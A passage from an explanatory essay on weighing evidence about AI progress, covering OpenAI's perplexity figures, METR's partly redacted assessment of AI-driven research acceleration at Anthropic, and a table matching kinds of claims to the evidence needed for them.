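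OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports an internal measurement relevant to emergence in the scale sense. The measurement is log-perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next token in text it was not trained on. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. The post describes new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics as emerging from progress on this measure, but acknowledges that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which value.

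In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz praises the disclosure but points out that the measure covers only pre-training and that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. If a passage has a total prediction error of 80 units, the average error per token is 0.80 if the model divides the passage into 100 tokens and 0.89 if it divides it into 90. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so readers need to know whether OpenAI corrected for it. Outsiders would need OpenAI's test text and its base models to repeat the measurement.

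### An outside check with most of the evidence missing

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a stronger source than a company's own announcement, but readers can check little of it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on that evidence.

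METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% CI 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. As with a specification curve, readers can learn more about the uncertainty from that range than from the single estimate.

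The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a far higher estimate from informal Slack polls, in which employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Expert users can misjudge a chatbot's effect on their work, as the woman with the crosswords can.

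METR had criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey in the report had a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. METR's willingness to disagree makes its later conclusions more informative, because approval from an evaluator that sometimes rejects a company's case has a higher likelihood ratio than approval from one that always agrees.

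A company's public account can also be too cautious. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public version was more definite than the private one. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2, but in private it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

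Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Even if the reasons for withholding the evidence are good, readers still can't examine it, as with a private user's log.

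Outsiders can sometimes use a published number to estimate something it doesn't directly measure. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used an Anthropic figure on code output to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work. He said that colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. Readers can redo his calculation and know where it might be wrong.

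### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table below combines the methods discussed so far. No journal or standards body has adopted it, and others could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

| Claim | Enough to investigate | Minimum for provisional belief | Extra check if a company makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the model produced this output | The prompt, reply, product and date | The raw log, with confirmation of its origin from someone other than the claimant | An outsider compares the log with the original records |
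| Rate: it does so this often | A count that includes the failures | Every attempt or a random sample, a written scoring rule and a confidence interval | Outsiders draw the sample and people score it |
| Cause: a named condition produces it | A few comparisons with a fresh chat | A registered test with new items, and an independent replication | The replicators choose their own items and can publish a failure |
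| Persistence and generalisation: it lasts and extends to new cases | One success with new material | Successful tests on later dates, with other users' histories and different wording | Outsiders choose the dates and the new cases |
| Mechanism or inner state: it reveals what is going on inside | A prediction on which rival explanations differ | Several kinds of test, usually including measurements inside the model, that count against the rivals | An independent team gets access to the model's internals |

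Two successful tests meet the minimum for a causal claim, but a reader who initially gave the claim a 1% chance would still be only about 72% sure of it. More surprising claims need more than the minimum. The table has no column for action because the evidence needed to act depends on the consequences, as in the chest-pain example.

The woman's few crossword clues in an old and a new chat are enough to justify investigating her causal claim. Anthropic's 26% is a claim about a rate, supported by a published scale and a stated method. To meet the standard in the last column, Anthropic would need to let outsiders draw a sample of the work and have people score it.
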